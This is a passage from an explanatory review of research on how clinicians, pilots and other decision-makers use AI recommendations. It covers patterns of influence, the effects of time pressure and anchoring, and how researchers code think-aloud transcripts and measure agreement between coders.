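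The drop from 63% to 50% is weak evidence for this. It was not statistically significant, and the 63% is probably too high. The researchers worked out the attendings' usual choice by majority from the decisions attendings made without AI, then included those same decisions when measuring agreement without AI, so many of them were bound to match. Everyone also decided without AI first, so practice may have affected the result.

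The 42% figure also doesn't measure how often clinicians followed the AI, because for two of the four patients the AI recommended what attendings usually chose. Only six of the roughly 30 decisions that matched the AI departed from that usual choice, so most attendings would have made the other 24 or so anyway.

Clinicians rated the AI as more useful when a chart explained which of the patient's features had shaped its assessment, but their choices did not match its advice more often. However, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, cites an earlier experiment with a larger effect on choices, in which AI advice significantly shifted doctors' final decisions about written sepsis cases.

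### Eleven patterns of influence

In the second study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians, all fellows, four complex patient cases each, three with AI and one without. This time the AI did more than recommend a treatment. A model found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, and the displays showed information from those patients' records.

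There were eight kinds of information, which the researchers call reasoning cues. Two listed features of the patient that were typical or unusual among similar patients. Two gave either an overall risk score or the difference in risk between treatment plans. Two showed how common a plan was among other clinicians and whether most had chosen the same one. The last two either only mentioned a plan or explicitly recommended one.

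The researchers identified eleven ways in which these cues influenced clinicians' thinking. The most familiar is *confirmation*, either of an assessment of the patient or of a plan. One doctor who had decided against giving fluids saw that most clinicians had done the same, and said that this "gives me a little reassurance".

In *acceptance*, the clinician has no plan yet and takes the AI's. All six doctors who saw a direct recommendation for a patient called Richard (a pseudonym, like the other patients' names) accepted its plan to take him off his second vasopressor. But most participants favored this plan whatever they were shown, so the recommendation may have changed little. Some of the six may also already have had the plan in mind, which would make their response confirmation. Clinicians rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment.

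*Adaptation* is the pattern in the 2023 study closest to negotiation. The clinician keeps the AI's plan but changes it to suit their own practice. When the AI suggested a second vasopressor, one doctor preferred to give fluids first and add the drug only if the patient didn't respond.

A cue can also make clinicians doubt their own plans, which the researchers call *second-guessing*. One doctor was inclined to stop a patient's fluids and give diuretics, selected that plan on the screen, and found that "pretty much nobody did that". The doctor then looked for other ways to deal with the excess fluid. Another doctor, deciding on Richard's treatment, would not necessarily have thought of diuretics, but saw them on the display and decided that they were reasonable. This is *considering alternatives*, which requires only that the AI mention a plan.

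In two other patterns, clinicians use the AI to choose between plans they already have in mind. In *plan preference*, they pick the plan with better predicted outcomes or the one other clinicians chose more often. In *acknowledging equipoise*, the AI shows no clear difference between the plans ("You could have done anything here," said one clinician), and they feel free to follow their usual practice.

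The other four patterns show how advice can be useful to someone who does not follow it:

- *Inspiration:* A surprising output starts a new line of thought. One doctor, puzzled that stopping both fluids and vasopressors was linked to the best outcome, realised that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure.
- *Justified rejection:* Disagreeing with the AI helps the clinician work out why. One doctor objected to withholding vasopressors and, in explaining the objection, arrived at a possible diagnosis that supported giving them.
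- *Uncertainty calibration:* The AI helps the clinician decide how much to prioritise finding out more. A middling risk score led one doctor to propose a small amount of fluid as a test.
- *Resolving contradictions:* The AI draws attention to facts that seem to conflict, and the clinician looks for an explanation.

Deborah's case shows why the last pattern matters for measuring influence. One display flagged her history of heart-valve disease, although a recent scan had found no significant problem. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further evidence, concluded that the old problem had resolved, and decided she could tolerate more fluid. The AI would have suggested the opposite. In a study that measured only concordance, these decisions would count as rejections of the AI, although the AI had helped shape them.

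### Diuretics with and without a prompt

Most of these patterns rest on what clinicians said about the AI while they were deciding, but a comparison from Richard's case does not depend on anyone saying that the AI influenced them. Every AI display for him mentioned diuretics in some form. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Of the six who saw no AI, only one considered diuretics. The doctors gave differing accounts of the AI's role, and Sivaraman and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the AI influenced them, perhaps partly subconsciously.

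This is some of the best evidence in either study that advice affects which options clinicians think about, but it is not conclusive. If the displays had made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 6% of the time. The researchers also found the pattern while searching their codes for themes, which makes a coincidence more likely than if they had predicted it. Some displays also showed that similar patients who received diuretics had been more likely to survive, so doctors may have been responding to that evidence rather than just to the mention of diuretics.

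The comparison also still depends partly on speech, because the researchers knew that a doctor had considered diuretics only if the doctor said so. A doctor without AI who silently ruled them out would count as never having considered them, while a doctor who saw the word on a screen had a reason to mention it. The final treatments avoid this problem and show the same pattern. Nine of 19 doctors with AI gave diuretics, against at most one of the six without it, though these numbers are too small to be conclusive on their own.

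### Partial acceptance in a larger experiment

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) looked for partial acceptance in physicians' choices rather than in what they said. In their online study, 228 US critical-care physicians made treatment decisions for complex sepsis cases, taking a median of 106 seconds per case. Each physician decided one case without AI and the others with one of three kinds of advice: a single recommendation, several options to consider, or options to avoid.

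The treatments formed a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. A choice counted as *adjacent* if it matched the AI's plan on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommended some fluid and no vasopressor, the same fluid with one vasopressor was adjacent. An adjacent choice roughly corresponds to accepting one part of a recommendation and adjusting the other.

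Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. The share of choices adjacent to the recommended plan stayed at about 33% overall, but it fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was.

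When the advice was poor, choosing a plan adjacent to the AI's recommendation helped, because adjacent plans were much more likely than more distant ones to be among those that a panel of five experts rated best. Physicians given a single recommendation chose a top-rated plan 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Unaided physicians chose one 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the result with a recommendation. The physicians evidently corrected much of the bad advice, but it is less clear that receiving advice improved their choices.

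These results support the idea that clinicians adapt advice, but a choice one step from the AI's plan does not show how the doctor reached it. One doctor may start from the plan and adjust it, while another may be surprised by it, reassess the patient from scratch and end up one step away. Sivaraman and colleagues think that reassessment was probably important. Physicians with a single recommendation were more likely than those with other kinds of advice to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan, but also to report that it had given them an initial plan, so both routes may well have been common.

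### How the categories compare with the pilots' strategies

Some of the clinicians' categories closely resemble strategies that the pilots used, while others share only a name.

| Clinicians | Closest pilot strategy | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Recommendation as confirmation (S10) | Yes |
| Acceptance | Check the first option (S3) or confirm it is best (S4) | Partial: the pilots always checked the option, but acceptance does not require a check |
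| Letting the AI decide when unsure ("consider" group) | Recommendation as fallback (S11) | Partial: the pilots had tried their own options first |
| Considering alternatives | Consider the first few options (O1) | Partial: pilots without AI also did this |
| Plan preference | Look for no highlights (S8) | Partial: both use AI information to choose between options |
| Negotiation and adaptation | Negotiate (S12) | No counterpart, despite the shared name |
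| Second-guessing | None | No counterpart, although one pilot reconsidered after failing to get his airport recommended |
| None | Use a prepared plan (S6) | No counterpart: clinicians had no time with the AI before the decision arose |

Pilots negotiated by editing the system's criteria, while clinicians left the AI's answer alone and changed the treatment.

The frequencies of the categories cannot be compared across the studies because each used a different unit. The study of pilots counted strategies per decision, the 2023 study grouped whole people, and the 2026 study coded individual thoughts. A clinician who used the AI for confirmation once and rejected it twice would be counted differently in each study.

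### When clinicians rejected advice

Clinicians resisted advice most when they thought guidelines already settled the question. Eight of the 24 participants in the 2023 study expected the AI to follow standard practice, which is to give fluids before vasopressors. One said, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Some experts now favour earlier vasopressors, so the AI was not necessarily wrong. Several experienced clinicians also judged the AI by whether it agreed with their own habits, and could dismiss it as a summary of what less skilled colleagues do.

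In the 2026 study, clinicians were more open to help with decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* describes a similar pattern among five clinicians, who were sceptical of AI for routine first steps in sepsis but more receptive when treatment became complicated.

At the bedside, clinicians can also examine the patient instead of immediately accepting or rejecting advice. Eleven participants in the 2023 study said that more bedside assessment would be a helpful next step. One explained that if the AI's advice on fluids differed from their own view, they would go into the room, raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, and do an ultrasound. Participants could not do this in the study. In the 2026 study, the researchers asked anyone who wanted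 more information what they would recommend without it. On a real ward, clinicians might have done a test in some of the cases where they rejected the advice or compromised, and the result could have supported either their own judgement or the AI's advice.

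## How time pressure and the moment of advice change its use

Checking an AI's advice takes time, and people who are short of time tend to stay with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. Time pressure can therefore make people follow an AI more if its advice comes before they have formed their own answer, and less if it comes after.

### Why a first answer tends to stick

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, attribute the influence of early advice to *anchoring*, a bias that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. When people see an answer before working out their own, they start from it and adjust. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop once they reach something plausible, which is often too soon. With less time, they would probably stop even sooner.

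For a yes-or-no question, they model how a person combines the facts $D$ with the AI's output $f$:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid D,f)}{P(\text{no}\mid D,f)}=\left(\frac{P(D\mid \text{yes})}{P(D\mid \text{no})}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{P(f\mid \text{yes})}{P(f\mid \text{no})}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The three ratios on the right measure how strongly the facts, the AI's output and the person's prior view favour "yes". A rational person gives each ratio an exponent of 1. Someone who anchors on the AI gives the ratio for its output an exponent $\beta$ above 1, and someone with confirmation bias gives the ratio for their prior view an exponent $\gamma$ above 1.

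In an invented example, the facts favour "yes" by three to one, the AI answers "no", and its record justifies odds of two to one for "no". A doctor with no prior view should reach odds of 3 × ½ = 1.5 for "yes" and give that answer. If she anchors with $\beta = 2$, the odds fall to 3 × ¼ = 0.75 and she follows the AI.

Now suppose she has already studied the facts and favours "yes" by two to one, and the AI's "no" should count as three-to-one evidence against it. The odds of "yes" are then 2 × ⅓, which is less than 1, so she should switch. With $\gamma = 2$ the odds are 4 × ⅓, or about 1.3, and she keeps her own answer. The formula describes both errors but has no term for time, so experiments are needed to find out how time pressure affects them.

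### Experiments with non-experts

Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 people online to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students, learning the right answer each time, and then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and the limit changed every nine students, in a random order for each participant. For eight students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. They chose cases of medium difficulty, in which a participant had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

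Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted increase was about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

There was no group without AI, so some of this improvement may mean that people judge students better when they have more time. But if hurried participants had been guessing, they should also have disagreed more often with the 28 predictions that the researchers left unchanged. Participants disagreed with about 10% of those at every time limit. They seem to have accepted the AI's answer when they could not finish their own assessment. The researchers had encouraged this by telling them that the AI was 85% accurate, although only 58% of the predictions in the test were correct.

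In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. This split helped participants reject wrong low-confidence predictions when they could also see the AI's confidence, but their overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* summarises a 2023 study by Shiye Cao, Catalina Gomez and Chien-Ming Huang in which lay participants made an initial decision in a spatial-reasoning or counting task before seeing the AI's recommendation. When they had more time, they were more likely to switch from their own answer to the AI's.

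Extra time made people agree with the AI less in the study where they started with the AI's answer, and more in the study where they started with their own. People with more time moved further from their starting answer in both studies, so the results don't conflict unless time pressure is assumed to have a single effect on reliance.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues, compared showing an AI recommendation before people made their own initial decision with showing it afterward, in a single task where lay participants chose medications. Under time pressure, participants were significantly faster when the recommendation came first, and about as accurate. This is what we would expect from anchoring, since someone who starts with an answer does not have to produce one.

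Swaroop and colleagues also found that time pressure marginally increased overreliance on advice that came second, whereas Cao's result suggests that it should fall. They think this probably depends on how rushed people were before and after the advice, which they did not test separately. Someone who has to hurry through the initial decision may have only a guess, so the advice that follows is in effect the first real answer they get. That would also explain a finding cited in *From 911 to Hospital*, that people relied more on AI when they had little time to observe the situation beforehand. Reliance probably depends on whether the person has formed a view before seeing the advice, which the order of the screens indicates only roughly.

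Time pressure may change how people use advice without making them feel less sure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, compared 280 AI-assisted estimates made under time pressure with 280 made without it. Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. The rise in reliance is small, and these averages alone do not rule out chance.

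### Trauma decisions against a clock

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Angela Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians trained in urgent decisions, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, from six US hospital systems. Each worked through 12 online vignettes based on real cases of injured children. In each vignette, a voice took an average of 91 seconds to describe the accident, the ambulance crew's findings and the hospital examination. Participants could answer at any time while listening, and a countdown clock gave them 30 more seconds after the voice stopped.

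The researchers analysed two decisions per vignette, whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. They chose cases in which a risk model put one of these decisions near the borderline. They excluded one participant who had trouble with the videos. The remaining 34 clinicians each made both decisions in 12 vignettes, giving 816 decisions in total.

Three of each participant's vignettes had no AI. Three had a display that gathered the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision when the voice stopped. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors, and nine of each participant's 12 recommendations were correct. Participants knew the system could make mistakes but not how often.

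Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* gives the overall accuracy for each type of support, and Mastrianni and colleagues break that accuracy down by when participants chose their final answer.

| Support | All answers correct | Chosen while the voice was speaking | Chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 55.8% | 56% | 55% |
| Information only | 56.3% | 55% | 65% |
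| Information and recommendations | 64.4% | 64% | 68% |

Clinicians did significantly better with information and recommendations than with no AI. After adjusting for differences such as case difficulty, the odds of a correct answer were 1.80 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The unadjusted percentages give a ratio of about 1.4. Information alone made no detectable difference.

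The recommendations probably explain only part of the improvement. The two AI displays looked the same while the voice was speaking, because no recommendation had appeared yet. But answers chosen during that time were already more accurate in the vignettes that would later show a recommendation (64% against 55%). Among answers chosen after it appeared, the gap was only three percentage points. The overall difference between the two displays was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so it could be due to chance. There was also no detectable difference in accuracy between decisions with correct and incorrect recommendations (p = 0.47), which is surprising if clinicians were taking their answers from the recommendations.

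AI support did not appear to slow clinicians down. The type of display had no detectable effect on when they gave their first answer (p = 0.87) or their final one (p = 0.34). However, many of them did not wait for the recommendation, which makes this result less reassuring.

### What clinicians did when the recommendation appeared

The researchers prepared a recommendation for each of 408 decisions, but in 134 of them the clinician answered and moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

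| What the clinician did | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Kept a right answer | 88 | 29 |
| Kept a wrong answer | 51 | 26 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 15 | 1 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 15 | 2 |
| Gave a first answer afterwards, and it was right | 29 | 6 |
| Gave a first answer afterwards, and it was wrong | Not stated | 6 |
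| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| Unexplained | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

The recommendation appeared in time for 274 decisions, but in 227 of those the clinician had already chosen an answer, so it could only confirm or contradict that answer. Clinicians switched to the recommendation in just 17 of the 97 cases where it contradicted their answer.

Their reluctance to switch protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using good advice. They kept 29 of 31 right answers after seeing an incorrect recommendation, and 51 of 66 wrong answers after seeing a correct one. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who had to decide before seeing a recommendation similarly accepted fewer recommendations, whether or not these were right. Some of the pilots in Zhang's study wanted to decide before seeing their system's recommendation, which would probably have made them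 less likely to accept both good and bad advice.

The 15 switches from right to wrong after a correct recommendation are odd, because they mean that clinicians dropped answers the system had just supported almost as readily as answers it had contradicted. Perhaps the clinicians were still thinking about the case and paid little attention to the advice. But the published breakdown may also contain an error. It omits the number of wrong first answers after a correct recommendation, and it leaves three decisions unexplained. If those 15 were really the wrong first answers and the three were the switches, clinicians would have dropped only four of the 118 answers that the recommendation supported, which seems more plausible.

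This matters most for clinicians who had not answered when the recommendation appeared, since they were the most likely to use it as a starting point. If the three unexplained decisions were wrong first answers, undecided clinicians matched a correct recommendation 29 times out of 32. If the slip occurred, they matched it 29 times out of 44, or 66%, not far above their accuracy without AI. They matched an incorrect recommendation six times out of 12. The recommendations may therefore have influenced undecided clinicians strongly or hardly at all.

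With AI, there were about 35 more correct answers in 408 than without it. Switching after the recommendation cannot account for most of this improvement, because it led to a net loss of one correct answer by the published counts, or a net gain of 11 if those counts contain the slip.

### What the clinicians said afterwards

After the last vignette, the researchers asked participants how they had used the recommendations, if at all. Eighteen said they had considered them and that the recommendations often arrived after they had made an initial decision, which matches the timestamps. Drexel University reports that these clinicians considered the advice only after deciding. That is too strong a description of the group's behaviour, because in at least 41 decisions a clinician gave a first answer when the recommendation was already on the screen.

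One emergency physician said the advice mostly confirmed existing plans but sometimes "made me step back". A surgeon found it "discomfiting" when the system disagreed. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations, some because the advice lacked nuance and others because they did not know how the system had been trained.

The timestamps cannot confirm who considered the advice and who ignored it, because participants could have kept their answers in either case. The published counts also pool all participants, so they do not show whether the 12 who said they ignored the advice switched less often than the 18 who said they considered it. The researchers could check this because they have each person's answers and timestamps. Even then, each participant gave one general description covering 12 recommendations, and may have treated some differently. A surgical resident raised a further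 difficulty by suggesting that doctors "quickly start to anchor on the AI unconsciously".

Earlier recommendations would reach more clinicians before they decide, but would probably be worse. In about half of all decisions, participants gave their first answer before they heard the findings of the hospital examination. A system advising them then would not have those findings either. AI for radiology can avoid this problem by analysing an image before the doctor opens it, but in an emergency the system receives information about the patient at about the same time as the team, or later.

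### Advice in a control room and in real emergencies

In a chemical plant, advice can easily reach operators before they know about a fault, because sensors can detect it first. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 chemical engineering students run a simulated formaldehyde plant. All of them could look up an on-screen procedure for each alarm. About half also had an AI that predicted faults, sometimes before any alarm sounded, and gave the cause and the steps to take. For some steps it recommended an exact control setting, such as how far to open a valve.

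Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants used this help in different ways. Some looked mainly at the AI's steps, and others at both the steps and the recommended setting. Some relied on the written procedures instead, while others looked at both the procedures and the AI, apparently to check one against the other. Of the six participants Abbas and colleagues examined closely, the one least familiar with the industry followed the AI's steps, and the one most familiar with it used the written procedures. Six people are too few to show that experience caused the difference, but the recordings captured these habits without participants having to describe them.

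The researchers also compared participants' control settings with those the AI recommended, because gaze does not show whether a person acted on what they saw. When a flood of alarms followed a second fault, participants' settings differed more from the AI's. They also took longer to act and opened more of the written procedures.

This is the opposite of the student-prediction task, where hurried people agreed with the AI more. The difference may be due to how much work it takes to follow the advice. Agreeing with a pass-or-fail prediction takes one click, but following a recommended control setting means readjusting the equipment every time the value changes. An overloaded operator may accept the advice and still be unable to keep up with it. The alarm flood also involved a reactor fault that needed constant, abrupt adjustments, so the fault, rather than the number of alarms, may have made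 the advice hard to follow.

A companion paper by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, covers 92 participants in four groups, who had paper procedures, on-screen procedures or AI support. People with paper procedures and colour-coded alarm priorities rated their procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups, including the group with AI, rated theirs. Those ratings measure how much people liked the support, so they can't be used to tell which of the habits in the gaze recordings a person had.

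Doctors in real emergencies also leave much advice unused. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* followed 18 physicians who used the decision aid TraumaFlow while treating 30 severely injured patients. Trauma teams neither carried out nor discussed 47% of TraumaFlow's 74 recommendations. The most common omission was tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, which teams did not give in ten cases where the patient may have needed it.

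The researchers judged 16% of the recommendations inappropriate for the situation, so the teams were right to disregard some of them. TraumaFlow's contribution is harder to judge when a team did what it recommended, because it ran alongside the treatment and teams often took the recommended action without anyone relaying the recommendation.

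## How speech is turned into coded strategies

To count strategies, a researcher needs a rule for deciding what each remark shows about a person's use of advice, and has to apply that rule to everyone. Two teams using different rules could report different counts from the same recordings.

### Coding one decision

Researchers usually record the participant's voice and screen, have software transcribe the speech, and correct the transcript by hand. For *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a think-aloud study of people asking chatbots about health, two coders corrected the transcripts while watching the recordings. They also went back to the video for details the words did not make clear. In studies of advice, the most useful such detail is often whether the person chose an option before or after seeing the recommendation.

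Researchers then divide the transcript into segments, one for each decision, and give each remark a short label. This is called *open coding* when they make up the labels as they read instead of using a fixed list. They merge labels that mean nearly the same thing, put the labels for each decision in time order, and name the strategy that the sequence fits. Finally, they count the decisions in which each strategy occurs.

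Here is an invented transcript of Paul, the pilot with no plan, thinking aloud after a passenger's heart attack. The times run from when he opens the table of airports.

| Line | Time | What Paul says | What the screen recording shows | Open code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | "Heart attack, so we need to land soon." | The table opens with Nantes marked as the top recommendation | Notes urgency |
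| 2 | 0:05 | "It's suggesting Nantes." | No taps | Reads recommendation |
| 3 | 0:09 | "Anything against that? The runway's long enough." | A tap on the row for Nantes | Looks for problems |
| 4 | 0:15 | "Weather's decent." | Weather details for Nantes | Looks for problems |
| 5 | 0:20 | "And nothing else is much closer." | Scrolling down the list | Compares with others |
| 6 | 0:25 | "Okay, we're going to Nantes." | No taps | Announces decision |

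A workable rule for *starting point* has three conditions: the recommended option is the first one the person mentions, the person refers to it as the system's suggestion, and the person checks it before deciding. Paul meets the first two in line 2 and the third in lines 3 to 5, so the coder counts one starting point. The more detailed scheme that Zhang and colleagues used for pilots would give the same decision three codes, because Paul considered only the first option (O2), checked whether it worked (S3), and made sure no other airport was better (S4).

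If Paul also said after line 2, "Good, that's where I was going to go anyway," he would be reporting an earlier choice and some reassurance. The coder would then assign *confirmation* and treat lines 3 to 5 as checks on his own plan. But the only evidence of the earlier choice would be a remark he made after seeing the recommendation, and an answer can easily feel like one's own idea once it is on the screen. If he had said "I'd go to Nantes from here" before opening the table, the timing would establish that his choice came first. That remark would not show that the recommendation reassured him, so a strict coder would want both remarks.

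A coder could not classify the decision without line 2, because the other five lines fit either strategy. They also fit a pilot who found Nantes on the map and never noticed the mark beside it.

Even the full transcript could mislead a coder. Ines had already chosen Nantes, but if she kept that to herself and spoke the same six lines, the rule would count her as using a starting point.

### How the three main studies did it

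The study of pilots and the two think-aloud studies of sepsis treatment all followed roughly these steps, but they differed in who did the coding and in what they treated as a code.

| | Pilots, 2024 | Sepsis, 2023 | Sepsis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 96, of which 72 with AI | 96, of which 72 with AI | 100, of which 75 with AI |
| Codes | 269 labels from the first four transcripts, merged into 18 groups | 23 labels in a shared list | 544 coded thoughts |
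| Coders | Two authors for four transcripts, then one author | Two researchers | Three researchers, at least two per transcript |
| Route to strategies | Order of the codes within each decision | Grouping clinicians with similar codes | Grouping similar thoughts, first by patient and then across patients |

The numbers of codes are not comparable, because 269 and 23 are counts of distinct labels, while 544 is the number of individual thoughts that the researchers labelled, about five per decision.

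In the study of pilots, two authors independently coded one transcript from each version of the tablet aid, then discussed and merged their labels. The first author alone coded the other 28 transcripts, which contained 84 of the 96 decisions, and added and revised labels. All of these labels fitted the existing 18 groups. This is a good sign that the groups covered what pilots talked about, although the same author decided what fitted.

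Zhang and colleagues used the 18 groups to draw out three broad themes, which they report as the pilots' opinions of the aid. They identified the pilots' strategies separately, by going back through the codes for each decision in time order and consulting the screen recording where they needed context. They do not describe a second, independent pass over this step. A second reader would have helped most here, because naming a strategy takes more interpretation than labelling a remark. The team also expected recommendations to prompt backward reasoning, and whoever named the strategies almost certainly knew which version a pilot had used.

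In their 2023 sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues transcribed 12.6 hours of speech with software and corrected the transcripts by hand. They read and discussed the transcripts before writing their 23 codes. Two of them then coded each patient case, resolved disagreements through discussion and refined the definitions where necessary. This protected better against one reader's habits than the pilot study's method did. However, the final grouping was fragile because a single remark could move someone out of the "ignore" group.

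Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 coding scheme was the most detailed. They recorded whether each thought was a hypothesis about the patient, an uncertainty or a plan, and whether the doctor eventually accepted it. They also recorded which AI information the doctor was looking at and, if the AI had clearly influenced the thought, how it did so.

The researchers give one doctor's reasoning about a patient, Richard, as an example. The doctor first thought that Richard's heart failure and poor kidney function would make it harder to give him fluids, and planned to give none and to stop his second vasopressor. The researchers linked none of these thoughts to the AI, because there was no sign that the doctor had looked at it yet. The doctor then tried out plans on the display, saw better predicted survival with diuretics, and adopted them. After that, the doctor was no longer in a hurry to stop the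 second vasopressor and kept it. The coding therefore captures a plan that the doctor formed alone and dropped after using the AI, whereas a record of the final treatment would omit it. But the display was visible throughout, so the coding would have missed it if the doctor had glanced at the display before forming the first plan and not mentioned it.

### When a participant denies any influence

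Doctors in the 2026 study often agreed with the AI but said it had made no difference to their decision. Sivaraman and colleagues did not count these cases as confirmation.

This rule helps because it separates agreeing with the AI's advice from using it. A doctor can say "I agree with that" about a plan she settled on minutes earlier. If every such remark counted as a confirmation, the number of confirmations would become closer to a measure of concordance, which coding speech is meant to improve on.

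However, the rule misses any influence that people fail to notice or prefer not to admit. It can also lead coders to misread an honest denial. "It didn't affect my decision" may mean only that the doctor would have chosen the same treatment without the AI. That is true of most people who use advice as confirmation, because the advice changes their confidence and not their choice. Ines could truthfully say that the tablet had no effect on her decision, and a coder who took this as a denial of all influence would miss a clear case of confirmation.

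The researchers do not say how many cases they excluded, so nobody can tell how much the rule lowered the count. A separate label for "agreed but denied influence" would have kept that information. They also compared doctors who had and had not seen diuretics mentioned for Richard, so they did not rely on self-reports alone. Using both methods seems sensible, because a person's own account can be enough to decide how to code one remark, but comparing groups can reveal influence that nobody mentioned.

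### Agreement between coders

If two people code the same transcripts separately, researchers can measure how well they agree. The simplest measure is the share of decisions they code alike, but coders would agree on some decisions even if they assigned codes at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses the code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

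Suppose two coders decide whether each of 40 decisions involved confirmation. Both say yes to 12 and both say no to 20. The first coder alone says yes to four, and the second coder alone says yes to another four. They agree on 32 of the 40, so $p_o = 0.80$. Each says yes 40% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the decisions and both say no to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. This makes $p_e = 0.52$, and

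$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

In *General practitioners' reasoning when considering the diagnosis heart failure*, a think-aloud study of family doctors, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as good, and above 0.80 as very good. These bands are conventions, and a moderate kappa may be respectable for a code that takes a lot of interpretation.

Kappa can be very low for a rare code even when raw agreement is high. After the engine failure, only one of the 16 pilots who had recommendations received the code for confirmation. If a second coder had read the same transcripts and assigned the code to nobody, the two coders would have agreed on 15 of 16 pilots, or 94%, but chance agreement would also have been 94%, so kappa would have been zero. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), a test of automated coding, one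 code had 93% raw agreement under one set of instructions but a kappa of only 0.20.

None of the three main studies reports kappa or any other measure of agreement between coders. All three relied on discussion, which can improve the final codes because each coder has to defend their reading to the others. But readers cannot tell from this how often the coders disagreed beforehand, or whether another team would have reached the same result. In the pilot study, the two authors were each still inventing labels when they coded the first four transcripts, so they could not have calculated a meaningful kappa from them. They would have needed a second round in which both applied the finished list of strategies.

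Other think-aloud studies have measured agreement between coders. For *Volumetric image interpretation in radiology*, which examined how people read scans made up of many layers, two raters coded a quarter of the participants and reached a kappa of 0.76 before one of them coded the rest. The study of family doctors reports 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.85 on whether a remark counted for heart failure, against it or neither. This slightly overstates agreement, because the coders had first set aside 14 of 286 segments where they disagreed about what the doctor was referring to. Counting those as disagreements would lower raw agreement to about 90%.

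Agreement between coders also depends on whether it is measured before or after their disputes are settled. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond to pushy users, agreement among three human coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79 on a similar scale after one person ruled on their disputes. According to the paper, the higher figure largely measures how consistent that person's rulings were.

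When several codes can apply to the same piece of speech, researchers may use the *Jaccard similarity* instead, which divides the number of codes both coders assigned by the number either assigned. If one coder gives Paul S3 and S4 and another gives him only S3, the similarity is one half. Three trained coders in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) scored 0.52 on about 285 messages after three rounds of practice and discussion, and a study of overlapping strategies might score no higher.

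Even perfect agreement between coders would not show that people had said everything relevant, because both coders read the same transcript. If Paul leaves out line 2, they can agree that he never mentioned the recommendation and both wrongly conclude that he didn't use it. A rule that codes unmentioned recommendations as unused may even raise kappa, because coders can easily tell when a recommendation wasn't mentioned.

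### What the counts can and cannot tell

One decision can involve several strategies. After the heart attack, four pilots with the recommendations version considered only the first airport. That group had four recorded uses each of S3 and S4. Both codes apply only to pilots who considered one option, so all four pilots must have received both. The counts therefore add up to more than the number of pilots, and one strategy can become more common without another becoming less common.

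Some schemes avoid overlap. *Registered nurses' clinical reasoning in home-based care* divided 19 retrospective reports into short pieces and gave each piece exactly one label for its role in the reasoning, such as observing, evaluating or planning, and one for its wording. This makes the coding easier to trace and repeat, but it would be less suitable for a strategy like confirmation, because evidence of confirmation may be spread across several remarks.

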